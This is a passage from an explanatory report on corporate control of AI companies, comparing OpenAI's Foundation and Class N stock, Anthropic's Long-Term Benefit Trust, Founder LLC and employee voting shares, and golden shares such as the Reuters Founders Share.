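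The appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, as Jennings's office summarized it, that at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. But California required one more "current" director to serve only the Foundation, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. On that reading, adding a newcomer left more people on both boards than California had negotiated.

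Christiano has unusually relevant expertise, and his presence should make the committee harder to mislead. But he and Kolter have only two of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board, so they would need at least four of the shared directors to reach the six votes required to remove anyone from the company's board. The nine shared directors can pass anything that takes a simple majority without them. If the original membership rules still apply, that includes removing Kolter and Christiano.

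### Replacing Altman

The company's October 2025 bylaws require a vote of two-thirds of its nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, reports this from the trial testimony of David Schizer, a Columbia law professor. Previously, a simple majority of the charity's board could dismiss the chief executive.

With six nonemployee directors at the time, dismissal took four votes. With eight, it takes six, so any three of them can keep Altman in his job. (The newsletter puts the number of allies he needs at two, which doesn't fit the rule it describes.)

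The Foundation could get around this by replacing the members of the company's board who were protecting Altman, and the new members could then dismiss him. If the Foundation's board acts by simple majority, six of its 11 directors could do this. Altman has one vote, so he would need five allies to stop them. The process would be slow and very public, giving staff and investors time to organize against it.

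### Going public

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but had not decided when to go public, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. There is no clear sign that the filing has since become public. OpenAI will have to make it public before marketing its shares, and the public version should describe Class N and the risks it poses to investors.

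In July, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, asked the SEC to pause the offering, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI disclosed those risks in full. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, argue that investors may not realize that a charity chooses the board and has a legal duty to put its mission first. They add that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

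Going public need not weaken Class N, because OpenAI generally needs the Foundation's approval to create new stock whose holders can vote for directors. But the Foundation can give that approval, and public shareholders will press it to do so. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that Class N and the safety committee's contract will both remain in place after the offering.

### The four questions

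| | 2015 nonprofit | 2019 capped-profit business | OpenAI Group PBC in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can choose most directors? | The nonprofit's directors | The nonprofit's directors, who also run the business | The Foundation's directors, through Class N |
| Who can replace the chief executive? | The nonprofit's directors | The nonprofit's directors | Two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, whom the Foundation can replace |
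| Who can sell or license the core assets? | The nonprofit's directors, within charity law | The nonprofit's directors, subject to Microsoft's contracts | The company's board, with the Foundation's approval for material sales; management for ordinary licenses |
| Who can change these rules? | The nonprofit's directors, within charity law | The nonprofit's directors, within charity law and their contracts with investors | The company's board and shareholders, with the Foundation's approval; the Foundation alone can give up Class N |

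Any new board would also have to honor Microsoft's rights. Microsoft has a license to the models, and Fortune (2025) reported that it can also use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first.

No investor controls OpenAI, and its documents don't give Altman control either. He could gain it if five other Foundation directors reliably voted with him, because nobody outside the Foundation's board votes on who joins it. Six directors' votes would also be enough to surrender Class N, after 21 days' notice to California's attorney general, and all six directors could also sit on the company's board.

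## A trust that elects the directors: Anthropic

Anthropic began as a business, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is older than the business it controls. Anthropic's founders gave power over the company in stages to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees, of whom there are up to five, own no shares in Anthropic but elect four of its seven directors. Like the Foundation's directors, they choose their own successors. They don't sit on the company's board, which avoids the biggest weakness of OpenAI's structure. But the founders and employees can overrule the trustees by acting together.

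### From a committee to a trust

When Anthropic was founded in 2021, its charter provided for an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. The company spent two more years on the design. When it closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended the charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust could hold, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

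Class T shares let the trust elect and remove certain directors. In September 2026, Anthropic merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, as loops notes. This didn't weaken the trust, because the rights belong to the class, however many shares it contains.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose, whereas most trusts look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. John Morley, a Yale law professor, and two lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, a firm that represents Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees must use their powers to make sure the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission.

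That is a weaker instruction than the OpenAI Foundation's duty to consider only the mission. Even fully independent trustees might therefore accept a risk that a single-purpose charity would refuse.

### Slow appointments

Anthropic tied the number of directors the trust could elect to dates and fundraising milestones. The trust would start by electing one of five directors, then two, then three. It reached the final stage in November 2024, according to AI Lab Watch. Zinner reports that it has been able to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

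The trust was much slower to use these rights than to acquire them:

| Event | Seats the trust could fill | Trust-elected directors in office |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024: Jay Kreps joins the board | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024: final stage of the schedule | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025: Reed Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 2026: Chris Liddell joins | 4 of 7 | 3 |
| April 2026: Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
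| May 2026: Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 |

The trust could have chosen a majority of the board from November 2024, but it didn't do so until 17 months later. That majority lasted about a month, until Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, resigned in May. loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still vacant in early October.

The size of the board may explain some of the delay. The board had five seats, too few for three trust directors, an investors' director, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. Filling the third trust seat would probably have meant removing one of the Amodeis or the investors' director. Enlarging the board to seven made room for everyone. If that is the explanation, the trust waited to take its majority until nobody had to leave, which suggests that the trustees weren't eager for a confrontation.

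An empty trust seat helps the founders, because Dario Amodei can normally break a 3–3 tie.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 left the trust with four of the seven seats, but Zinner notes that one of them needs additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority. If the approver rejected every candidate for the fourth, the board would again have three trust directors and three others. The trust's majority therefore depends partly on who gives that approval and how freely they can refuse it.

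### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board, which included Dario and Daniela Amodei, chose the first five trustees after a search that took about a year:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the global health charity Evidence Action
- Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND
- Zach Robinson, who ran the US arm of the charity Effective Ventures
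- Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026

Since then, existing trustees have chosen new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew any number of times. Anthropic has said that the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company, and under the final prospectus they must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

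Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on that committee. She can do so because Anthropic, like SpaceX, is exempt from Nasdaq's rule on independent committees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board. As far as Zinner's account goes, the committee only receives advance notice of new trustees, so Amodei can't veto a candidate, though she and her colleagues can object before the trustees vote.

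The trust has often been short of members. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, leaving three members until Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined in June 2025. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees that October: Shah (the chair), Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. The fifth seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

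With four trustees in office, a majority of three could choose most of Anthropic's directors, choose the next trustee, and decline to renew the fourth trustee's term. Short terms help remove a trustee who does no work, but they also make it easy to drop one who disagrees. Longer, non-renewable terms would protect dissenters better.

#### Money and jobs

Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of Bernanke's appointment that trustees hold no equity in the company. They therefore lose no money if a profitable model is delayed. This is an advantage over an ordinary board, because directors of technology companies usually receive shares and would lose money from the delay.

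Trustees who own no shares can still have a financial interest in the company. Their fees could give them one if the company could cut them, and so could the prospect of a job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic while he was a trustee. But his move shows other trustees that they could get an executive job at Anthropic, and those who want one have little reason to annoy the founders. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave the trust would solve this with few drawbacks, though it might put off some candidates.

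### What the trust can and can't do

Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They don't approve model releases, set prices or decide what Claude may refuse to do. They advise the board and executives, who don't have to follow the advice.

The trustees' real power is over the directors. Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees can't order a delay, but they can raise their concerns with the four trust directors. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three directors and instruct the chief executive to wait. If they refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others. Replacing directors could take weeks, so this power protects better against a reckless strategy than against a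 single reckless release.

Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The first is unusually well suited to an AI company because it could alert the trust to a deal far too small to count as a sale of substantially all the assets. Advance notice gives the trust time to act through its directors, but it doesn't help if the trust seats are empty or the directors see nothing wrong.

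The trust can directly block only a narrow set of changes, mainly those that would worsen the terms of its own stock. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which is true if the directors it elects vote together.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and from the start included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities would grow as the trust gained power. The exact thresholds were in the charter, which Anthropic did not publish itself.

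The rules have since changed at least three times:

| Period | Votes needed to change or override the trust |
|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | One route required majorities of the founders' voting common stock and of the Series A preferred stock, among other votes |
| From November 2025 | One route required 85% of the voting power |
| Early October 2026 | Converting Class T to ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes |
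| After the listing | The founders and employees, acting together |

The 85% figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It was one of two alternatives, and the other may have been easier. The October 2026 charter had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust, so loops inferred that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, a separate, then-private document. Anthropic published that agreement later that month as an exhibit to its prospectus.

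Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders vote through the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. The employees vote through Class E, a new class of stock.

#### Class E stock

Class E goes to Anthropic's employees, except the co-founders. It carries no economic rights and a vote on only a few matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. An early report of the plan, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described the class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

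Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. This rule is sensible because a rival could otherwise gain votes in Anthropic by hiring its staff. At Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, departing founders may have taken high-vote shares with them to OpenAI.

#### How the new rule compares with 85%

An invented example shows how much the rule has changed. Suppose that in early 2026 the founders had 20% of the voting power, other employees had 30%, and outside investors had 50%. To override the trust by the 85% route, the founders and all the other employees would have needed another 35 points, or 70% of the investors' votes. Investors with slightly more than 15% of the total vote could have stopped them.

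The new arrangement makes it easier for insiders to overrule the trust because, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can do so without the support of any investors.

The change also makes it harder for investors to overrule the trust. Under the 85% rule, investors could have removed the trust on their own if the founders and employees had sold enough shares to bring their combined stake below 15%. The founders' 50.1% doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues more stock, so outside investors can no longer do this, even if they buy every Class A share. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether investors or founders are the greater threat to Anthropic's mission.

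#### An attempted override, vote by vote

Suppose Anthropic has a very profitable new model. The four directors the trust elected want to test it for six more months, and the other three want to release it now. The founders decide to take away the trust's right to elect directors.

They could start with an ordinary charter amendment, which needs three approvals under Delaware law:

1. *The board.* The four trust directors vote against the amendment and the other three vote for it. It fails, 4–3.
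2. *Shareholders as a whole.* The founders vote the Class F share in favor. It has 50.1% of the votes, so this would pass even if every public shareholder objected.
3. *Class T, voting separately.* The amendment would worsen the rights of Class T, so that class gets its own vote. The trust holds the only share and votes no.

The trust can therefore stop an ordinary amendment twice, once through its directors and once through its share. The founders now have to use the override:

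1. *The founders.* They decide how to vote the Class F share by majority. While all seven remain, four are enough, so three founders who side with the trust can't stop the others.
2. *The employees.* They vote their Class E stock. If they refuse, the attempt fails and the trust stays in place. If they agree, the founders can overrule the trust.

If the override takes the form of a charter amendment, the four trust directors could still refuse to pass the board resolution it normally needs. Changing the trust agreement instead would avoid that problem. For example, the founders and employees could replace the trustees, and the new trustees could then elect different directors without a charter amendment.

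The trust's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive while the employees were still deciding, but that would probably make the employees less sympathetic to the trust.

### Would employees protect the trust?

After the listing, the employees are the main obstacle to a determined group of founders taking away the trust's power. They may sometimes defend it, because many joined Anthropic out of worry about the dangers of AI, and those who work on a model are better placed than any trustee to know when it isn't ready.

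There are also strong reasons to doubt it. Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company the employees work for. Most employees also own ordinary shares or options, which would be worth less if the trust held back a successful product. The same people therefore hold both the vote and a financial stake, even though Class E formally separates the two.

The closest real case is the staff revolt that helped return Sam Altman to OpenAI in November 2023. Those employees were about to sell some of their shares at a high price, and the directors had given them very little explanation for firing him. The board might have done better if it had explained itself more fully, but distant trustees would be unwise to count on employees siding with them against a popular chief executive.

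An employee vote is still much better than no check. The founders would have to tell thousands of people what they wanted to do and why, so a quiet takeover would be almost impossible.

### The debate over the trust's independence

#### Undisclosed terms

For more than three years, Anthropic asked the public to trust a body whose rules it kept private. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust and that outsiders couldn't tell how easily. He later obtained the charter and found nothing terrible in it, which he called "a small positive update".

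One clause that worried him is probably harmless. Morley and his co-authors had written that the company could enforce the trust, and so could stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue, so somebody else needs the right to make the trustees follow the rules. Enforcing the existing rules is different from changing them, so the clause probably doesn't let investors control the trustees, even though it sounds that way.

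loops later raised another concern. The trust appeared to be a party to a private voting agreement, which might have restricted its choice of directors. Anthropic answered much of this criticism by publishing the trust agreement and a stockholders' agreement with its IPO papers in October 2026. The timing is hard to admire, because US securities law was by then pushing it toward disclosure, and it could have published the terms in 2023.

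#### Expertise

Anthropic's prospectus describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the first five trustees, and he left in 2024. The four in office when the company listed came from global health, national security, economics and astrophysics, and none had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

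This matters more because the trust hasn't elected safety experts to the board. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Liddell, a former White House official, and Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. A computer scientist chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee, and Christiano is now a member.

Anthropic replies that these people have other relevant experience. It emphasized that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That is a good argument for Narasimhan in particular, since deciding whether a drug is safe enough to sell is a lot like deciding whether to release a model. Daniela Amodei said that Stubbs follows the evidence even when it contradicts his field. Choosing good directors also depends more on judgment about people than on technical knowledge.

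Directors who can't assess the evidence depend on the staff who present it. If managers say a model passed its tests, a director with no background in AI may not know which test is missing. At least one trustee and one trust-elected director should know enough about AI to ask about missing tests.

#### Ties to the founders

The founders had a large part in choosing the first trustees, and those trustees or their successors have chosen every trustee since. Some of the first five came from circles close to the founders. Shah, the only one still serving, had been managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. Robinson came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, as did several of Anthropic's early investors.

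It would be unfair to conclude that these people do what the founders want, because in 2023 few people outside those circles took advanced AI seriously enough to volunteer. The more recent trustees have established reputations, and Bernanke in particular has little to gain by pleasing Anthropic, though he may have less time to challenge it.

#### Whether the trust will use its power

The trustees' willingness to act against management is the hardest thing to judge. There is no public account of the trust removing a director or of a trust-elected majority overruling the Amodeis. By contrast, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified under oath that the committee twice asked for delays. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of comment from the trust on the company's progress. Such yearly comments would be more useful if the trustees also disclosed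 any disagreements with management.

In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who studies stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights, discussed Anthropic's trust and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Financial independence takes away a trustee's reason to give in for money, but it doesn't give them a reason to fight. A trustee who starts a dispute with the founders of one of the world's most valuable companies risks a public row and losing the position, while one who does nothing can expect to avoid conflict and be reappointed.

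Anthropic's defenders have a good answer to the opposite worry, that unaccountable trustees could wreck the company. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trustees can be overridden, so a foolish or captured trust need not be permanent. But the same override can be used against a trust that is right, and the founders, whom the trust may need to restrain, hold half of the override power.

#### After the founders leave

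Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. KSL reports that Class F will eventually disappear and that the board will then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which make it slower for an outsider to replace the board. After Class F disappears, the trust could be the only body with a lasting right to choose most of the directors.

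Anthropic has also planned for Class T ending up with someone who isn't bound by its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but this is a modest safeguard, because a hostile holder could choose directors who interpret them loosely. The trustees in office when the founders leave will therefore matter far more than the present ones, and probably nobody who was at Anthropic in 2023 will have interviewed them.

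### The four questions

| | Anthropic shortly before the listing | Anthropic after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can choose most directors? | The trust, though one of its four seats was empty | The trust, though one of its four seats needs additional approval |
| Who can replace the chief executive? | The board | The board, where the trust's four directors are a majority if all the seats are full |
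| Who can sell or license the core assets? | The board, with shareholders for a full sale and advance notice to the trust of some transfers | The board, with the founders' votes for a full sale; management for ordinary licenses |
| Who can change these rules? | The board and shareholders, with the trust's consent for a conversion of Class T | The board and the founders; the trust can block changes to Class T unless the founders and employees overrule it |

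No single person or investor is the answer to any of these questions, so nobody has captured Anthropic in the sense used here. But just three trustees can pick most of the board if they get the approval they need for the fourth seat, and four founders can take that power away from them if the employees agree.

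## Control shared among founders: Anthropic's Founder LLC

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes for the company's first five years. At its IPO in November 2026, Anthropic issued the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, to the Founder LLC. Seven of the company's co-founders are members of this limited liability company, and four of them must agree before it can use the controlling vote, whereas Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each control their companies alone.

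Anthropic planned the share as protection from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It then asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement, which The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared to the one at Palantir, a data analytics company. Approval would make those shareholders' own votes worth less, but they may have accepted this because a listing would let them sell their shares easily.

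### Half the votes with a tenth of the shares

Anthropic's seven founders each own about 1.4% of the company, or about 10% together. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives a higher figure for Dario Amodei, 2%, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

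Their stake will probably shrink a lot, because each founder has pledged to give away 80% of it. Lichtenberg adds that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. Ordinary supervoting shares would need far more votes each to give the founders a majority after such gifts:

| | Founders' combined stake | Votes per share needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| At the IPO | 10% | Just over 9 |
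| After each gives away 80% | 2% | About 50 |
| After each gives away 98% | 0.2% | About 500 |

(These figures assume that every other share has one vote. Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares would lower them somewhat.)

Shares with ten votes each, as at Meta and SpaceX, would have given the founders a majority at the IPO, but they would have lost it almost as soon as they began giving shares away. The Class F share keeps their control intact when they donate their wealth or the company issues new shares.

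The drawback for ordinary shareholders is that once the founders have given away 80%, a decision that lowers Anthropic's value by $100 billion will cost the seven of them only about $2 billion. They would still care about such losses, since at the $1.5 trillion valuation in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), even 2% of one founder's original stake is worth over $400 million. A small stake may also make them more willing to delay a profitable model.

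The founders can also vote their ordinary shares. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company in non-voting stock, so the founders have about 15% of the ordinary votes. If all seven agree, they control about 57% of the general vote.

### Four votes out of seven

Any four members can direct the whole 50.1%, as Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out. If members leave without being replaced, the number needed falls:

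| Members | Needed for a majority | Able to prevent a majority | Others Dario and Daniela Amodei need, if they vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | None |

When no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share splits its votes in the same proportion as the Class A shares, which the public can buy. If 70% of the Class A votes favor a proposal, the Class F share casts 70% of its votes in favor and 30% against. The proposal still gets 70% overall, so ordinary shareholders decide the outcome.

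Seven people can't tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, so this rule matters mainly when someone abstains or the group has an even number of members. With six members, three founders who know that most Class A votes would go their way could win by refusing to agree with the other three.

### Leaving the group

A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reproduces a Reuters report on an early copy of the prospectus. Judging by the 98% figure, "too many" seems to mean nearly all of the founder's shares.

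The rule on quitting keeps votes away from people who have joined a competitor, but it also penalizes founders who resign in protest, because they lose a vote that could have helped stop what they were protesting.

Removal for cause is more worrying, and its effect depends on who decides what counts as cause. If Anthropic's board decides, the directors elected by the trust can prevent abuse. If the other members decide, four founders could expel the three who disagree with them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have the most to gain if he alone could decide what counts as cause.

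*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that each founder can also name successors in a confidential ranked list. These lists make it less likely that resignations would leave the Amodeis in control of a three-member group. But shareholders can't tell who might inherit a seventh of the controlling vote, or whether that person knows anything about AI.

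Successors also affect how long the share lasts. Lichtenberg reports that it disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Reuters reports that it starts to end when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. The arrangement would end within the founders' lifetimes under Lichtenberg's account, but under the Reuters account it could outlast them all if enough successors are willing to serve. The Reuters account seems to me more likely to be complete, since the published prospectus still provides for successors.

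### The board after Class F

Once the Class F share is gone and Anthropic's board is staggered, only one of its three groups of directors will come up for election each year. KSL notes that companies once used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but that most large US companies have switched to electing every director annually.

Suppose a hostile buyer then acquires most of the Class A shares. The trust still elects four of the seven directors, so the buyer can compete only for the other three seats. If each group of directors includes one of those seats, the buyer needs three annual meetings to win them all, and would still have only a minority of the board.

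If the trust's special stock had disappeared too, all seven seats would be open to the buyer. With directors elected in groups of two, two and three, the buyer would need two annual meetings to win four seats. The delay would give directors about a year to find another buyer or persuade shareholders to change their minds. It would also protect directors who deserved to lose their seats, because shareholders could remove them early only for cause.

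### Palantir's version

Palantir went public in 2020 with a special class of stock, also called Class F, held in a voting trust for founders Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen. The number of votes the stock carries adjusts to give the founders up to 49.999999% of the total. As long as all three take part, two of them can decide how to vote it.

| | Palantir | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the general vote | Up to 49.999999% | 50.1% |
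| Founders needed at the start | 2 of 3 | 4 of 7 |
| Minimum holding | A combined total, originally 100 million shares | Apparently about 2% of each founder's original shares |
| If a founder leaves the company | Can keep a say | Loses membership |
| If a founder dies | The remaining founders continue, with a lower minimum holding | Loses membership, but can have named a successor |

The difference between Palantir's 49.999999% and Anthropic's 50.1% is small in practice, since Palantir's founders need almost no outside support to win a vote. Membership matters more, because deaths and withdrawals could concentrate Palantir's founder votes in one person, while the Anthropic founders' share is supposed to end before that happens. Palantir's founders can also vote on the whole board, but Anthropic's trust limits its founders to voting on three of seven seats.

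### Does sharing control prevent capture?

Dario Amodei cannot direct the Class F share alone. Any four of the other founders could use it to vote him off the board, a risk Musk does not face at SpaceX.

However, the group is less independent of Dario Amodei than a group of seven might seem, because his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, is also a member. If they vote together, they need only two of the other five for a majority. As a rough measure of this advantage, suppose the other five each decide by tossing a coin. The siblings would win in 26 of the 32 possible outcomes, or 81%. A founder with no ally would be on the winning side 66% of the time if the other six tossed coins.

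Founders don't vote at random, and the Amodei siblings can disagree. The bigger concern is that the other five founders work for the company Dario Amodei runs. Scripps News lists Tom Brown as chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan as chief science officer, Sam McCandlish as chief architect, Jack Clark as head of public benefit and Chris Olah as the leader of interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. Any of them who opposed the chief executive could lose influence over work they care about, even though they are rich enough not to need the salary.

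The seven have also stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020. That is a reassuring sign of their commitment to a shared project, but people who have agreed for so long may share blind spots. A group whose members were chosen to check one another would probably include some people who hadn't been friends and colleagues for years.

Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021 but has no part in directing the Class F share, according to a footnote in the prospectus. The footnote describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder." Anthropic had called him a co-founder in October 2026, less than two weeks before it filed the prospectus. Dina reports that Anthropic said his role had not changed.

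Mann's exclusion may be innocent. Dario Amodei had publicly counted seven co-founders as early as 2024, so Anthropic didn't invent the number for its IPO. If Mann were included, the LLC would have eight members, a majority would take five votes, and a 4–4 split would give the decision to Class A shareholders. He will presumably receive Class E stock, because the prospectus doesn't count him among the co-founders barred from holding it. He would then vote alongside other employees on whether to let the founders overrule the trust.

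Even if Dario Amodei could count on all six of his cofounders, he would not have captured Anthropic as long as the trust's four directors and the employees remained independent of him. Sharing the Class F vote among the founders makes capture somewhat harder, but the trust is the more important protection because its trustees can refuse him without risking a job at Anthropic.

### The company's reasons and the objections

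Anthropic describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ya Libnan reports that the company also gives examples of putting the mission ahead of revenue. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety.

Those decisions are decent evidence that the founders will give up some revenue, but they came before the founders had any extra votes. Anthropic can reply that it can no longer choose its investors. Public shareholders might be less patient, particularly if a competitor is growing faster.

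The trust already offers much of that protection, though, because public shareholders couldn't replace most of the board even without the Class F share. The share also gives the founders control of the other three seats and a veto over full sales and most charter amendments. They can use that veto against the trust as well as against investors. If the trust's directors wanted to merge Anthropic with a more cautious competitor, four founders could stop them.

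Investors mainly object that they provide most of the money and get almost no say. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A shareholders generally can't affect the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote". The exception is when the founders fail to reach a majority. The company also admits that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term. Wise calls a controlling group of seven "concerningly small" and says shareholders must take its members' suitability on faith.

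There is also a safety argument against shutting shareholders out. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years, it had resisted shareholders who raised these concerns at its annual meetings. Anthropic's structure would let its founders ignore such shareholders too.

A fixed end date would have addressed part of this objection. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends a seven-year limit, which would have required the founders to ask ordinary shareholders for an extension in 2033. Investors in Anthropic's public offering, the largest ever, accepted the terms without an end date.

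### The four questions

| | What any four founders can do through Class F | Who else has power over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who can choose most directors? | Choose three of seven | The trust elects the other four, one of them with additional approval |
| Who can replace the chief executive? | Vote him off the board, but not dismiss him from his job | The board can dismiss him |
| Who can sell or license the core assets? | Approve or block a full sale | The board must also approve a full sale; management can grant ordinary licenses |
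| Who can change these rules? | Approve or block most charter amendments | The board and any class whose rights would suffer; employees, if the founders want to overrule the trust |

Approving ordinary licenses is the main decision that the founders don't share. As chief executive, Dario Amodei can approve one without asking the other six, unless the board has reserved that decision for itself.

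## Golden shares and other vetoes over a sale or a change of purpose

Anthropic's founders can block a full sale of the company because they hold most of the general vote. A golden share can give a similar veto to someone without those votes. It is a special share, often a single one, that lets its holder veto specified decisions or make specified appointments, however little of the company they own.

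The right to appoint most of a board is much more powerful than a veto. Suppose a charity can veto any sale of Larkspur AI. The charity can stop the founder from selling to a reckless competitor, but it can do nothing if the founder becomes reckless. If the charity could instead choose most of the directors, as Larkspur's trust did, those directors could dismiss the chief executive as well as vote down a sale.

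OpenAI's Class N stock carries both powers, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors and must also approve actions such as material asset sales. Anthropic's Class T share is mainly a right to appoint, with a veto over a narrow set of changes. (Anthropic's Class F share is neither kind, since its power comes from its share of the general vote.)

### The Reuters Founders Share

The news agency Reuters created its Founders Share when it went public in 1984. A separate body, the Founders Share Company, holds the share, and its directors are called trustees. They protect the Trust Principles, under which Reuters must provide unbiased news and must never pass to "any one interest, group or faction".

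Thomson, a Canadian information company, bought Reuters in 2008, and the combined company, Thomson Reuters, issued a similar share. According to its annual report for 2025, the trustees get their extra votes if an owner they haven't approved reaches 15% of the voting shares, or gets or tries to get control of 30%.

At 15%, the trustees can copy the votes of all the other shareholders. The rules written for the 2008 merger multiply those copied votes by 100. Suppose a buyer with 25% wants to replace the board, and the other shareholders are divided:

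| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 25 | 0 |
| Other shareholders | 30 | 45 |
| Founders Share | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 3,055 | 4,545 |

The buyer would win by 55 to 45 without the Founders Share. If the trustees choose to use the share, the buyer's votes hardly matter and the other shareholders decide the result.

At 30%, the 2008 rules let the trustees cast as many votes as they need to win if they think copying votes won't be enough to protect the principles, provided approved owners hold no more than 35% of the votes. The trustees could then elect the whole board. If approved owners already have a majority, the trustees get no extra votes.

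#### Its record

The share's clearest success came early, after the newspaper owner Rupert Murdoch had built up a stake of more than 15% around the time Reuters went public. The trustees told him to reduce it or they would sell the shares for him, and he sold. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, then the trustees' chairman, told this story in 2014 to The Baron, a website edited by a former Reuters journalist, in *Principles and power*. He had heard it from his predecessor, so some details may be embellished.

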